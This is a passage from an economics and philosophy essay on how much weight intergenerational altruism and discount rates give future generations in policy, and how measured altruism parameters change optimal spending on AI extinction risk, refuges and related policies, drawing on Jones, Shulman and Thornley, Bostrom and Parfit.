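The 10% and 20% are assumed for illustration. Their effect also depends on the starting weight. If β is 0.067, as in Cordoba's calibration, adding 20% raises the combined weight on all later generations from about 7% to about 9% of the weight on the present generation. Nesje's calculation also leaves out the possibility that parents would leave less to their own children if the government did more for all children.

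*Social discounting outpredicts temporal discounting in intergenerational judgment*, a study of 5,801 people by Law, Amormino and colleagues, provides some evidence that concern for strangers is the right thing to measure. Future people are socially distant as well as distant in time. The study found that social discounting, or how much less people cared about socially distant others, predicted their judgments about future generations better than temporal discounting did. We can learn little about social discounting from a bequest to one's own child.

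However, Nesje's model doesn't explain why Cropper and colleagues' respondents gave so much weight to lives a century from now, because total concern in the model still falls by the same proportion every generation.

### Counting future people as well as their parents' concern

So far, future people have counted only because people alive today care about them. A planner could also count future people's wellbeing directly, but would then have to decide whether their parents' concern for them should give them extra weight.

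Eden starts with two generations of equal size, parents and children. The planner adds up the wellbeing of both, and the parents' wellbeing includes their children's wellbeing with a weight β. If the planner treats the generations equally and β is 0.5, an extra unit of wellbeing for the children counts as 1 for them and 0.5 for their parents, or 1.5 in total. An extra unit for the parents counts as only 1, so the parents' altruism leads the planner to give more weight to the children.

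Farhi and Werning (2007), in *Inequality and Social Discounting*, get a similar result in a model of inequality. If the planner cares only about the first generation, the best policy lets inequality grow without limit while everyone's consumption falls towards zero. Giving later generations even a small weight of their own makes the planner more patient than the families.

Eden then adds the grandparents, who care about the parents just as the parents care about the children. To keep the arithmetic simple, everyone in this example cares only about their children's own consumption:

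| Whose wellbeing the planner counts | Weight on grandparents | Weight on parents | Weight on children |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three generations, ignoring altruism | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parents and children, including altruism | Not counted | 1 | 1.5 |
| All three generations, including altruism | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Once the grandparents count, parents and children have equal weight again, because each has an older generation that cares about it. Altruism also leaves the relative weights unchanged if the planner discounts later generations. With a discount rate of 25% per generation, the weights on parents and children are 1.625 and 1.3. Their ratio is 0.8, the same as the planner's discount rate would give without any altruism. Changing β multiplies both weights by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 0.8.

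Eden proves that this holds for infinitely many generations, including when parents care about their children's total wellbeing, under three conditions. First, the population must grow or shrink at a constant rate, though it can change in any way if parents' concern for each child doesn't depend on how many children they have. Second, the planner must discount later generations less steeply than families do. If the planner discounts them more steeply, β alone determines the long-run discount rate instead. Third, wellbeing must add up across people and generations, with no interactions between them.

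Real populations don't grow at a constant rate, so Eden estimated how much this matters. Eden used historical population growth and United Nations projections to 2100, then assumed a population decline of 0.1% a year. Eden also took β from Cordoba and assumed that parents of larger families care somewhat less about each child. If the planner treats all generations equally, ignoring altruism changes the yearly discount rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. Over a century, that error would change the weight on future wellbeing by about 1%. If the planner discounts later generations by 10% a year, the error can reach 0.15 percentage points.

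Cordoba's β is at the low end of the published estimates. A higher β would increase the error, but probably not by much, since the error arises only because family sizes change over time.

A more serious objection is that the result counts the wishes of people who are already dead. Eden replies that this follows if the planner aims to satisfy people's preferences, since someone can prefer that their grandchildren do well after they die. It is harder to justify if wellbeing consists only of experiences. Even then, Eden argues, a reliable promise about the future can make people happier while they are alive. To keep that promise later, the planner has to choose between parents and children as if the grandparents' wishes still counted. But Eden acknowledges that a norm of keeping such promises might raise wellbeing in some periods and not others, and that without this norm there may be no reason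 to consider past generations.

If the planner leaves out past generations, altruism matters more for the next few decades. For a planner who treats generations equally, ignoring altruism makes the discount rate about 0.25 percentage points too high over 25 years and 0.07 percentage points too high over a century. Long-run rates hardly change, because each distant generation gets nearly the same extra weight as the one before it.

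For a constant population in which parents care about their children's total wellbeing, that extra weight is β/(1 − β), or between 7% and 44% in the calibrated models. The altruism parameter is therefore a modest adjustment for a planner who already gives each future generation a full weight of 1, but it determines the whole value of the future for a planner who counts only people alive today.

### Comparing populations of different sizes

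Eden's model takes the population as given, so Eden warns that altruism may still matter for comparing populations of different sizes, as we must when evaluating extinction.

Suppose the parents in the three-generation example could give up one unit of wellbeing to ensure that the next generation exists, and each child's life would contain 10 units. Ignoring altruism, the benefit is ten times the cost. Now suppose that β is 0.5 and that parents value a child's existence at exactly β times the wellbeing in the child's life. The parents' concern raises the benefit from 10 to 15, and the grandparents' concern for the parents raises the cost from 1 to 1.5. The benefit is still ten times the cost, so altruism would cancel out here too.

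Measured altruism parameters do not necessarily tell us how societies value long-run AI outcomes. If having children at all were worth a further 6 units to the parents, the benefit would rise to 21, or fourteen times the cost. A planner who followed Eden could ignore the measured parameter when dividing consumption, but would still need other evidence about how people value the existence of a next generation, because bequests don't reveal how much parents value having children.

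### Counting the same benefit twice

Cost-benefit analysts have a similar problem with people who are alive at the same time. Suppose a public project would give a mother and her adult daughter £100 of benefit each and cost each £150 in tax. The benefits total £200 and the costs £300, so the project looks bad. But each also values a pound of benefit to the other at 60p. If an analyst includes this, each appears willing to pay £160, and the project seems to be worth £320.

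The analyst has overlooked that people who care about each other also care about each other's taxes. Each woman would gain £160 from the benefits, lose £150 in tax, and count the other's tax as a further loss of £90, leaving her £80 worse off. Beeson, Chilton and colleagues, in *Citizen Preferences and BCA*, trace the warning against this mistake to Theodore Bergstrom, who attributed it to a "naïve benefit–cost analyst". A better question is how high the total cost could go before the mother would rather do without the project, given that her daughter pays half. The answer is £200, or £100 each, the same amount they would be willing to pay if neither cared about the other.

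Altruism does make a difference if people care more about one part of another person's life than about the rest. A mother who wanted her daughter to be safer, but didn't care what it cost her daughter, would pay the full £160. Someone might also care a great deal about humanity's survival and much less about how rich other people are. Researchers would have to find out which kind of concern survey respondents had before adding up their answers.

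Eden corrects the same mistake across time by including grandparents' concern for their children. If a planner counts parents' concern for their children, but not grandparents' concern for the parents who make the sacrifice, altruism is included in the benefits but left out of the losses.

Counting altruism at all also faces a moral objection, versions of which Eden attributes to the philosopher Ronald Dworkin and the economists Paul Milgrom and Itai Sher. If I support a flood defence because I think the people it protects matter, my support is a judgment about their wellbeing, which the planner has already counted. Adding my satisfaction would count the same moral reason twice. It would also give more weight to people whom others care about more, so saving a child with a large, loving family would be worth more than saving an orphan.

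The economist Debraj Ray replies that parents' love is more than a moral judgment. A father whose son is seriously ill may lie awake for months, and his distress is a harm in addition to his son's illness. Eden finds this plausible but thinks the dispute matters little for dividing consumption between generations, since altruism mostly cancels out there.

Ray's reply is strongest for close family. Feelings about the tenth generation are much less likely to affect people's daily lives the way a sick child does. Concern for people that far away looks more like a moral judgment, so the double-counting objection is more convincing for distant descendants, who make up most of the people whose lives extinction would prevent. But the objection applies only if the planner also counts future people directly, because otherwise they are counted only once, through the concern of people alive today.

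To include people's concern for each other without the usual errors, Beeson and colleagues suggest asking people to value a project as if they didn't know which position in society they would occupy. The answers would then reflect both benefits and taxes for everyone. In their model, this method correctly identifies projects whose winners could compensate the losers, and gives every person's preferences equal weight whatever their income. But the model has a fixed number of people, so it doesn't settle whether someone should also imagine being a person who exists only if the project goes ahead.

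### When citizens disagree

In all of these examples, everyone cares about the future to the same degree. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025) found that people differ in whether their concern for later generations is impartial, and that those with impartial concern are more likely to endorse altruism and utilitarian principles. A planner who wants one set of weights must combine these views, and the result depends heavily on the method.

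Suppose half the population has a β of 0.6 and the other half has a β of 0.2. The planner could ask each group how much weight it puts on every later generation and average the answers. Alternatively, the planner could average the two parameters to get 0.4 and apply that figure once per generation:

| Generation | Weight with β = 0.6 | Weight with β = 0.2 | Average of the weights | Weight from the average β |
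|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Grandchildren | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Great-grandchildren | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.112 | 0.064 |
| Tenth generation | 0.006 | 0.0000001 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |

The two methods give children the same weight, but by the tenth generation the average of the weights is almost 29 times the weight from the other method. The less altruistic group gives that generation almost no weight, so the average comes almost entirely from the more altruistic group.

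In *Heterogeneous intergenerational altruism*, Millner (2016) points out that standard models have people impose their own preferences on their descendants. In the table, someone with a β of 0.6 assumes that every later generation will also have a β of 0.6. Millner instead considers people who care about their descendants' wellbeing as those descendants will see it, even if the descendants' altruism differs from their own.

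If each later generation is also an even mix of the two groups, both groups expect it to pass on 0.4 of its concern, on average. The more altruistic group puts weights of 0.6, 0.24 and 0.096 on the next three generations, and the less altruistic group puts 0.2, 0.08 and 0.032. The more altruistic group always cares three times as much, but both groups' concern falls by 60% with each further generation. Millner shows more generally that people who respect their descendants' preferences agree about the long-run discount rate, however altruistic they are themselves.

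Averaging these revised weights gives 0.4, 0.16 and 0.064, the same as applying the average β. So averaging the parameters makes sense if people defer to their descendants, but not if they insist on their own weights for every generation, in which case the weights should be averaged instead. The example also assumes that altruistic parents are no more likely than others to have altruistic children. If they were, they could expect altruistic descendants, and average concern would fall more slowly.

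Majority voting would give a different answer. If 60% of people had a β of 0.2, the group with a β of 0.6 could lose every vote on how much to spend, and its strong concern for the tenth generation would have no effect. Most survey results on discounting have the same limitation because they are medians, which don't show how much the most concerned people would be willing to pay.

Averaging weights can also make a society's plans unstable. In the table, the average weight falls by 60% between the present generation and its children, but by only 50% between children and grandchildren. The present generation would therefore want its children to save more for the grandchildren than the children will choose to save using the same method. Gonzalez, Lazkano and Smulders (2014), in *Second-best national saving and growth with intergenerational disagreement*, find a similar bias towards the present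 when a government adds up the preferences of generations alive at the same time, because people care less about future generations than about themselves. They also find a bias towards the future, because younger people care less about what older people consume. When the bias towards the future is stronger, a government may support institutions that commit the country to slower growth.

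## What altruism parameters do in models of AI risk spending

A society that had settled on how much it values later generations could use that value to decide how much to spend on reducing AI risk. But an AI catastrophe in the next decade or two would also kill people alive today, so most models of this decision value their survival too. The altruism parameter matters only as far as it changes the combined value.

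### Jones's spending model

In the model Jones published in 2025, humanity faces a single risk of extinction at the end of a period of about ten years. People can spend part of their income, x, on reducing the risk, which leaves them less to consume during the period. If humanity survives, they get the rest of their lives, which are worth V. They should keep spending until

marginal utility of consumption = fall in risk from one more dollar × discounted value of V

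At $10 million per life, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of dying, which is more than a year's GDP per American. Whether it makes sense to spend anything like that much depends on how much risk the money would remove. Jones assumes that the risk of extinction is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending could remove, and α determines how fast spending removes it. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ is one half, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. A typical 40-year-old has 40 years left now but 30 at the end of the period, so Jones lowers the value of the rest of their life from $10 million to $7.5 million.

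With these numbers, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation gives no weight to future generations.

To include future people, Jones adds a term W_F to V. W_F is the value of each future life multiplied by N_F, the effective number of future people relative to the present population. Jones values a future life at $20 million, because a newborn has about twice as long to live as a 40-year-old, and sets N_F to 1, which counts one future generation the size of the present one. Optimal spending then rises to 29.5% of GDP.

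Jones assumed both numbers rather than estimating them from anyone's behaviour. Jones also describes the change as equivalent to tripling V, but tripling V would give only about 27%. The published 29.5% corresponds to adding $20 million to $7.5 million, which multiplies the value at stake by 3.67.

### Replacing the assumption with measured weights

An altruism parameter can supply N_F instead. With a constant population and constant wellbeing, N_F is the combined weight on all later generations, β/(1 − β), which runs from about 0.07 to 0.45 in the calibrated models. With Jones's other baseline values, the condition for optimal spending reduces to

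e^(6.93s) = 4.23 × M × (1 − s)²

where s is the share of GDP spent and M = 1 + 2.67N_F is the factor by which future generations increase the value at stake. The left side rises with spending because each further dollar removes less risk than the one before. The term (1 − s)² falls because people who have already given up a lot of consumption find it harder to give up more.

The table shows optimal spending as a share of GDP for different values of N_F and different shares of the risk that spending could remove. The first column and the 29.5% figure are Jones's results, and the others come from solving the same equation.

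| Share of risk that spending can remove | No future generations | N_F = 0.07 | N_F = 0.45 | N_F = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.9% | 7.7% | 14.5% | 19.9% |
| 50% | 15.8% | 17.7% | 24.2% | 29.5% |
| 80% | 20.8% | 22.7% | 29.1% | 34.2% |

In the middle row, increasing the weight more than sixfold, from the lowest measured value to the highest, raises spending only from about 18% to 24% of GDP. Uncertainty about how much of the risk spending can remove matters more. Even with no concern for the future, it moves optimal spending between 5.9% and 20.8%. A government using this model would usually learn more by finding out whether safety research works than by getting a better estimate of altruism. The exception is the top row, where the highest measured weight more than doubles the budget.

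Spending responds weakly to N_F because of diminishing returns. Each doubling of the value at stake adds less than ten percentage points to the budget. Even an N_F of 19 (β = 0.95) would raise spending only to about 55% of GDP. The effect on risk is smaller still. The chance of extinction is 0.67% under the baseline budget, compared with 0.65% and 0.59% under the budgets for the lowest and highest measured weights.

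These results may overstate what the measured weights add, because much of the next generation is already alive and so already counted in V. If all of today's adults had already had their children, only grandchildren and later descendants would not already be counted. N_F would then be between 0.005 and 0.14, and optimal spending between 16% and 19%. The weights also mostly miss cross-dynastic altruism, which biases the results in the other direction. The calculation also gives descendants' existence the same weight as their consumption, which bequests can't justify.

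### When the best budget is zero

Spending is worthwhile only if the benefit of the first dollar exceeds its cost. In the baseline case, the benefit is 4.23 times the cost. If the risk of extinction were 0.1% instead of 1%, the benefit would be 0.42 times the cost, and Jones finds that the best budget would be zero.

Including future generations could change that answer, but only if N_F were above about 0.51. The whole measured range is below that threshold, whereas Jones's assumed value of 1 would justify spending 4.9% of GDP. When the case for spending is this close, whether a government should spend anything can depend on whether the weight is measured or assumed.

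Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the removable share from none to all, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million and the length of the period from 5 to 20 years. With no weight on the future, optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was zero in 33.1% of the simulations. With N_F at 1, it averaged 18.4% and was zero in 15.0%. When Jones let the risk range up to 10% and gave the future no weight, the average was 20.7%, so widening the risk range raised average spending slightly more than adding a whole extra generation did.

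In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones declined to name an exact figure but thought the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. In about 65% of the simulations, spending at least that much is justified without any concern for future generations.

### What the money would buy

Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, praises the model as bold and transparent but questions several of its assumptions. Jones motivates the model with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to avoid a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Lashkari points out that people knew what they were paying for then, while it is less clear what AI safety investment would consist of. Total investment in AI was only about 1% of American GDP at the time, so the model's baseline safety budget would have been about sixteen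 times that amount.

Most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how fast companies develop AI. If safety requires slower development, people lose some of AI's benefits as well as the money spent, and Jones's model leaves out those lost benefits. Optimal spending can fall when spending becomes more effective. If a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk instead of half, optimal spending would fall from 15.8% to 12.5%, because a smaller budget would remove most of that risk.

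Lashkari also asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual. Frick argues that people have reason to value humanity's survival for its own sake. If people do value it this way, V and W_F together would still be too low.

Some of the catastrophes on Lashkari's list wouldn't kill anyone. For example, AI might cause mass unemployment or concentrate economic and political power in a few hands. An altruism parameter measured from bequests would suit these cases better than it suits extinction, because the descendants would exist either way, and a parent who leaves money to protect a child from poverty is already making a similar choice. But the bequest wouldn't show how much the parent cares about other people's children.

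### A cost-benefit test without future generations

Shulman and Thornley start from a list of policies and ask whether their benefits exceed their costs. They estimate that the American government could fund all of them for less than $400 billion over ten years. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, and up to $10 billion would go to AI safety and governance. They expect the package to lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

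This would save an expected 181,500 American lives. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and the benefit comes only after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion, and about 80% of it, or $517 billion, goes to Americans alive today.

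The package therefore passes with an altruism parameter of zero. The weak point is the figure of 0.1 percentage points, because it is a judgment. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a large set of worlds that might be ours, given what we know, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They think 0.5 points is more realistic.

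Counting only the benefit to living Americans, the package breaks even at just under 0.08 points. If it achieved only 0.05 points, that benefit would be about $259 billion, less than its cost, and supporters would need another reason to fund it. They could cite concern for later generations, but only to the extent that the package prevents extinction or permanent collapse. Humanity might recover from a disaster that killed five billion people, in which case most later generations would still exist.

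### A planner with an unlimited horizon

Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)*, instead model a planner who adds up humanity's wellbeing over all future years and counts every year after extinction as zero. The planner doesn't distinguish between people alive now and people born later. How much later people matter depends on the yearly discount rate, which they vary from 0.2% to 5%.

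The first question is how much risk of immediate extinction the planner would accept in exchange for faster growth. Suppose AI would raise growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, and the discount rate is 3%. The planner would accept a risk of up to 45% with a curvature of 1, 0.28% with a curvature of 1.5, and about 0.001% with a curvature of 2. Anyone deciding whether to build the technology would therefore need to settle the curvature before most other questions.

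They then ask what share of consumption the planner would give up every year, forever, to make AI safe. The table shows their results for a curvature of 1 and growth of 30%. The last row uses their formula with an annual discount rate of 10.8%, which is what Cordoba's β of 0.067 implies over a 25-year generation.

| Yearly discount rate | To avoid certain extinction in 100 years | To avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction |
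|---|---|---|
| 1% | More than 99.9% | 98.3% |
| 3% | 92.0% | 87.5% |
| 5% | 27.0% | 81.3% |
| 10.8% | 0.1% | 74.1% |

The sacrifices are so large partly because consumption grows so fast that someone who gave up 87.5% of it would return to their original standard of living after about seven years.

The discount rate has fairly little effect on how much a planner would spend to prevent an immediate danger, but it almost entirely determines spending to prevent extinction a century away. Growiec and Prettner believe their range of discount rates covers the realistic values, but the calibrated models of family behaviour imply rates of roughly 5% to 11% a year, and most of these estimates are above that range. A planner who used Cordoba's weight would give up about a thousandth of consumption to prevent certain extinction in 100 years.

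Survey answers suggest a much larger sacrifice. The median respondent in Cropper and colleagues' survey gave lives a century from now about a thousand times the weight implied by a constant discount rate of 10.8%.

### Trading growth against risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones asks when people should stop using a dangerous technology. In the simplest version, AI raises growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. People choose how many years to use it, and if they survive, they keep the income level they have reached.

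Lashkari shows that people should stop using AI when a year of life becomes worth ten times a year's consumption, where ten is the growth rate divided by the risk. Today a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. If the curvature is 1, each year of growth adds 0.1 to that ratio, so people use AI for 40 years. They run a 33% risk of extinction and, if they survive, end up about 55 times as rich. If the curvature is 2, the ratio rises much faster, so they stop after about four and a half years and a 4% risk of extinction.

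This simple version has no separate term for later generations, and adding one need not change the answer. Suppose later generations together count half as much as the present one, and would inherit the same income and face the same risk. Including them makes another year of growth worth 50% more, but it also makes another year of danger 50% worse, so people would stop at the same point whatever the altruism parameter. The parameter does matter in Jones's spending model, because only the present generation pays for safety.

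Curvature is again the harder problem. Lashkari derives a value of about 0.3 to 0.8 from studies of how the value of a statistical life rises with income. In that range, a year of life never becomes worth ten times consumption, so people in the simple model would keep using AI indefinitely. Lower curvature matters much less in the spending model, where lowering it from 2 to 0.5 would raise the baseline budget from 15.8% to about 19% of GDP.

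The growth assumption may also be too generous. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that large gains won't come until AI can do the vast majority of the tasks that hold production back. The danger could arrive sooner, because an AI superhuman only at software could help someone attack the financial system. If growth were 5% and the yearly risk still 1%, people should stop when a year of life was worth five times consumption, but it is already worth six times consumption, so they would never start.

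### When the living and later generations disagree

An altruism parameter matters more when the benefits of a gamble go mainly to people alive now. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only existing people and compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. Superintelligence might cure ageing and disease, but people who die before it arrives will miss the benefits. Bostrom finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

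A simple example shows how concern for later people could change this. Suppose people alive today have 40 years left, and superintelligence built now would give them 200 if it went well. If they waited, later generations would build it safely and live for 200 years anyway, but everyone alive today would die first. The highest risk of extinction worth accepting is then

1 − (40 + 200N_F)/(200 + 200N_F)

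| N_F | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 0.07 | 75% |
| 0.45 | 55% |
| 19 | 4% |

The lowest measured altruism weight hardly affects the decision. The highest makes people noticeably more cautious, but they would still accept worse than even odds. Only a weight far above any that economists have inferred from families would make them refuse all but small risks. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* reaches a related conclusion, that selfish actors should take riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole.

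In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic objected that ordinary people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that counting only existing people might be one part of a more complete view, and did not defend it as correct. The objection is about what existing people want, so it applies even if future people have no moral claim of their own.

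### Developers who don't bear the whole cost

All of these calculations assume that someone chooses on behalf of everybody. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead study firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Once enough firms compete, each keeps racing even though it expects to lose from achieving artificial general intelligence. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to develop AI, and they may still race even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI can. Citizens' concern for their descendants won't slow such a race unless a government acts on it or the firms make an agreement that reflects it.

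*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) does not assign a value to the future. The regulator in Gan's model minimizes the probability of catastrophe without exceeding a limit on the services customers lose or delaying any advance in AI by more than 12 months. In one scenario, AI developed at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. If customers give up the equivalent of about two months of services, and the lab uses that computing power for safety research early on, the probability falls to 51%.

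This is useful for finding the cheapest way to reduce risk, but someone still has to set the limit. A regulator who valued later generations highly would have reason to let customers lose four months of services instead of two. So the altruism parameter, or something like it, enters through the choice of limit.

### Policies that help only later people

Shulman and Thornley call policies that would do little for anyone alive today "pure longtermist goods". Their main example is a refuge, a large shelter whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. A refuge can hold only a tiny fraction of the population, so V has almost no effect on the calculation.

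The next table compares a refuge with a policy that prevents the catastrophe altogether, when each lowers the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. It uses Jones's values of $7.5 million for the rest of a living person's life and $20 million for a future life, without discounting, and shows the benefit per person alive today:

| Policy | N_F = 0 | N_F = 0.07 | N_F = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
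| Prevents the catastrophe | $7,500 | $8,900 | $16,500 |
| Provides a refuge | $0 | $1,400 | $9,000 |

Moving from the lowest measured weight to the highest multiplies the value of the refuge more than sixfold but less than doubles the value of prevention. If nobody cared about later generations, the refuge would be worthless, but prevention would still be worth $7,500 per person.

Shulman and Thornley want governments to fund refuges according to what citizens are willing to pay for them. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year. This figure of $5 is illustrative but modest given the measured weights. With N_F at 0.07, paying $5 a year for ten years would be worthwhile if the refuges lowered the risk of extinction by just 1 in 28,000.

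Shulman and Thornley point out that the usual worry about double-counting altruism doesn't apply to refuges, since future generations won't pay for them.

A more serious difficulty is that a refuge would save few people's descendants. If 10,000 people survived out of eight billion, almost every family line alive today would end. However high their β, a parent with purely dynastic altruism would have almost no reason to pay for the refuge unless their own children had a place in it. The figures in the table's second row therefore apply the weight people put on their own descendants to a future made up almost entirely of other people's. The altruism parameter matters most for refuges, but the relevant parameter is cross-dynastic, and it can't be estimated from bequests and family size.

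## Whether present people's concern should decide

Even if economists could measure exactly how much citizens care about future people, including strangers' descendants, a government would still have to decide whether to use that number. Climate economists have argued over much the same choice. William Nordhaus infers the weight on future wellbeing from how people save and invest, which is called the descriptive approach. Nicholas Stern, who led a 2006 review of climate economics for the British government, bases the weight on ethics, which is called the prescriptive approach.

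Mogensen (2019), in *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿*, compares the rates at which Nordhaus and Stern discount future wellbeing. Nordhaus uses a pure time preference of 1.5% a year. Stern rejects pure time preference and discounts wellbeing by only 0.1% a year, to allow for the chance of human extinction. If wellbeing stayed constant and people not yet born counted in full, the whole future would be worth about 67 years of present wellbeing at Nordhaus's rate and 1,000 years at Stern's.

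### The case for using people's own trade-offs

Nordhaus argues in part that a government should not accept a low return on a public project when the same money would do more for future people elsewhere. A discount rate that matches market returns rules out such projects.

Nordhaus also thinks that very low rates have absurd implications. In 2007 he imagined a flaw in the climate that would permanently lower the world's consumption by 0.1%, starting in 2200. On Stern's assumptions, people today should give up to 56% of a year's consumption to prevent it. With a pure time preference rate of 1.5%, the same calculation gives about 0.4%.

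Economists also disagree about whose values should count. Nordhaus accused Stern of adopting "the lofty vantage point of the world social planner". Citizens will pay for the policy, and they already weigh the present against the future whenever they save, borrow or put a child through college. An economist who replaces their trade-offs with a philosopher's overrules them about their own money. Even someone who thinks people save too little might hesitate to overrule them.

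But respect for people's choices is a weaker argument when those choices harm someone else. A man who spends everything at 40 and is poor at 80 made that choice for himself. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across* (2019) argues that respect for preferences gives some support to discounting within one life but none to discounting between generations, because the people who gain and the people who lose are different. Nordhaus's method may also mismeasure the preferences it is meant to respect, since Nesje showed that people's saving can fail to reflect their concern for other families' children.

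The argument about returns doesn't apply to extinction, because better investments can't compensate people who never exist. Respect for the citizens who pay is still a good reason to find out what they would spend to prevent extinction, but not to infer the answer from interest rates, which show only how people trade consumption over time.

### What a democracy can ask its citizens to pay

Shulman and Thornley make the political argument without relying on market returns. They consider a government that treats the loss of all future generations as overwhelmingly bad. It might pay scientists large salaries to stay out of fields that carry even a tiny risk of that loss, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. To fund these measures, it would have to raise taxes on consumption and cut pensions, medical care and parks. Shulman and Thornley argue that voters would soon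 remove such a government, and that there would be clear moral objections to imposing the policy against their will.

They also think that governments can get most of the safety without going so far. The best ways to reduce the risk of extinction, such as AI safety research and monitoring for new pathogens, already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. More expensive measures would add less because they partly duplicate the cheaper ones. In one example, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people, and such an outbreak has a 10% chance of destroying humanity's long-term potential, for an overall risk of 1%. Halving either probability cuts the overall risk by half a percentage point, and then halving the other cuts it by only another quarter of a point.

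Similarly, in Jones's spending model, counting a whole future generation nearly doubles the safety budget but lowers the risk of extinction only from 0.67% to 0.56%. Both results depend on what safety costs, though. If the only reliable protection against AI were to delay very profitable systems for decades, citizens could accept far less protection than later generations would need.

Shulman and Thornley hope that citizens' concern for the long-term future will grow, as environmentalism grew from a fringe movement into a major political priority in about six decades. They think longtermists, who give special importance to how the long-term future goes, should try to persuade the public, and governments should then fund only what people have come to support. They want longtermists to keep to this limit in private as well as in public, because voters might refuse to work with longtermists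 they suspected would use power to impose heavier burdens.

Parfit, in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, replies that this kind of argument can't tell us how much future people matter. He separates two questions: whether a community is right to care less about distant effects, and whether its government should override a majority that does. For example, a majority might want to wage an aggressive war and care nothing about the foreigners it would kill. A democrat might think the government has to do what the majority wants, but that wouldn't show that the majority was right.

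This is compatible with Shulman and Thornley's view, because their advice is for governments. But it limits how a measured parameter can be used. A minister might have good reason to follow the average citizen's concern for the future, but a citizen deciding how much to care can't settle the question by looking up the average.

Future people also can't vote. Democracies already limit what majorities may do to people who can't vote, such as children, so protecting future people from the present majority need not be undemocratic. Extinction makes the problem worse in one respect, because voters can usually reverse their predecessors' mistakes, but after extinction there would be no voters to do so. The possibility of extinction also makes it harder to apply the idea of representing future people, because whether any will exist depends on the decision.

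### Claims that don't depend on affection

Stern holds that future people's wellbeing matters whether or not their ancestors care about them. A girl born in 2150 with a painful disease will suffer just as much if her great-grandparents never thought about her. The philosopher Simon Caney argues that a person's place in time doesn't make them more deserving or their needs less urgent. John Broome, another philosopher, notes that many in his field find pure time preference reprehensible.

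Nordhaus described Stern's rejection of pure time preference as a product of British utilitarianism, which judges actions by the total wellbeing they produce. Mogensen points out that John Rawls, probably utilitarianism's most prominent critic in the twentieth century, and Caney also rejected pure time preference.

Parfit argues that a discount rate combines several reasons for giving future effects less weight, and that we should judge these reasons separately. At 5% a year, one death today counts for as much as about 300 million deaths in 400 years. If doctors will probably have learned to treat radiation sickness by then, we should expect a leak of nuclear waste to cause fewer deaths, but each death would be just as bad. If future people will be richer, an extra dollar will help them less, and we can count that directly too. Some of them may be poorer, however, and a discount rate based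 on time alone would wrongly give less weight to their gains. Parfit restated some of his objections in a 1992 chapter with the economist Tyler Cowen.

Parfit gives a similar answer to the worry that future people's interests could demand unlimited sacrifice. Perhaps no generation has to give up more than a certain amount for later ones, but that would limit our duties without making the benefits to later people any smaller. If we could prevent either a small catastrophe soon or a huge one later, and both required the same sacrifice, a discount rate could still lead us to prevent the small one. The same reply answers Nordhaus's example. People today may be entitled to refuse to give up half a year's consumption, even if the harm after 2200 matters as much as Stern thinks.

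These arguments are strongest when future people will exist whatever we do. If a government allowed AI to entrench a brutal dictatorship, the people living under it in 2150 would have a serious complaint. If AI killed everyone in the 2030s, the victims would have a complaint, but nobody would be alive in 2150 to have one. Someone who thinks we owe things only to people who will actually exist could reject all pure time preference and still not count the absence of later generations as a loss in itself.

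The 1,000-year figure for the value of the future at Stern's rate therefore also depends on the premise that it is good for people with happy lives to come into existence. Frick rejects the argument that humanity should be preserved in order to add happy lives, but defends preserving it on other grounds. Scheffler thinks that living people need humanity to have a future if their own lives are to have a point.

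The complaint against the dictatorship faces a related problem. Large policies change who meets whom and when they have children. After a few centuries, perhaps nobody alive would have existed if an earlier government had chosen differently. On some accounts of harm, the policy hasn't harmed these people, because it didn't make them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Mogensen concludes only that it is hard to explain why these people's suffering matters by saying that we harmed them, not that their suffering is unimportant.

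### Consumers and citizens

The philosopher Mark Sagoff objects to treating everything people want as a consumer preference. In the early 1980s he described asking his students about Disney's plan to build a ski resort at Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Many would have enjoyed skiing there and few wanted to hike there, but nearly all thought the government should not allow the resort. They judged as citizens that the valley should stay wild, even though they would have bought tickets as consumers.

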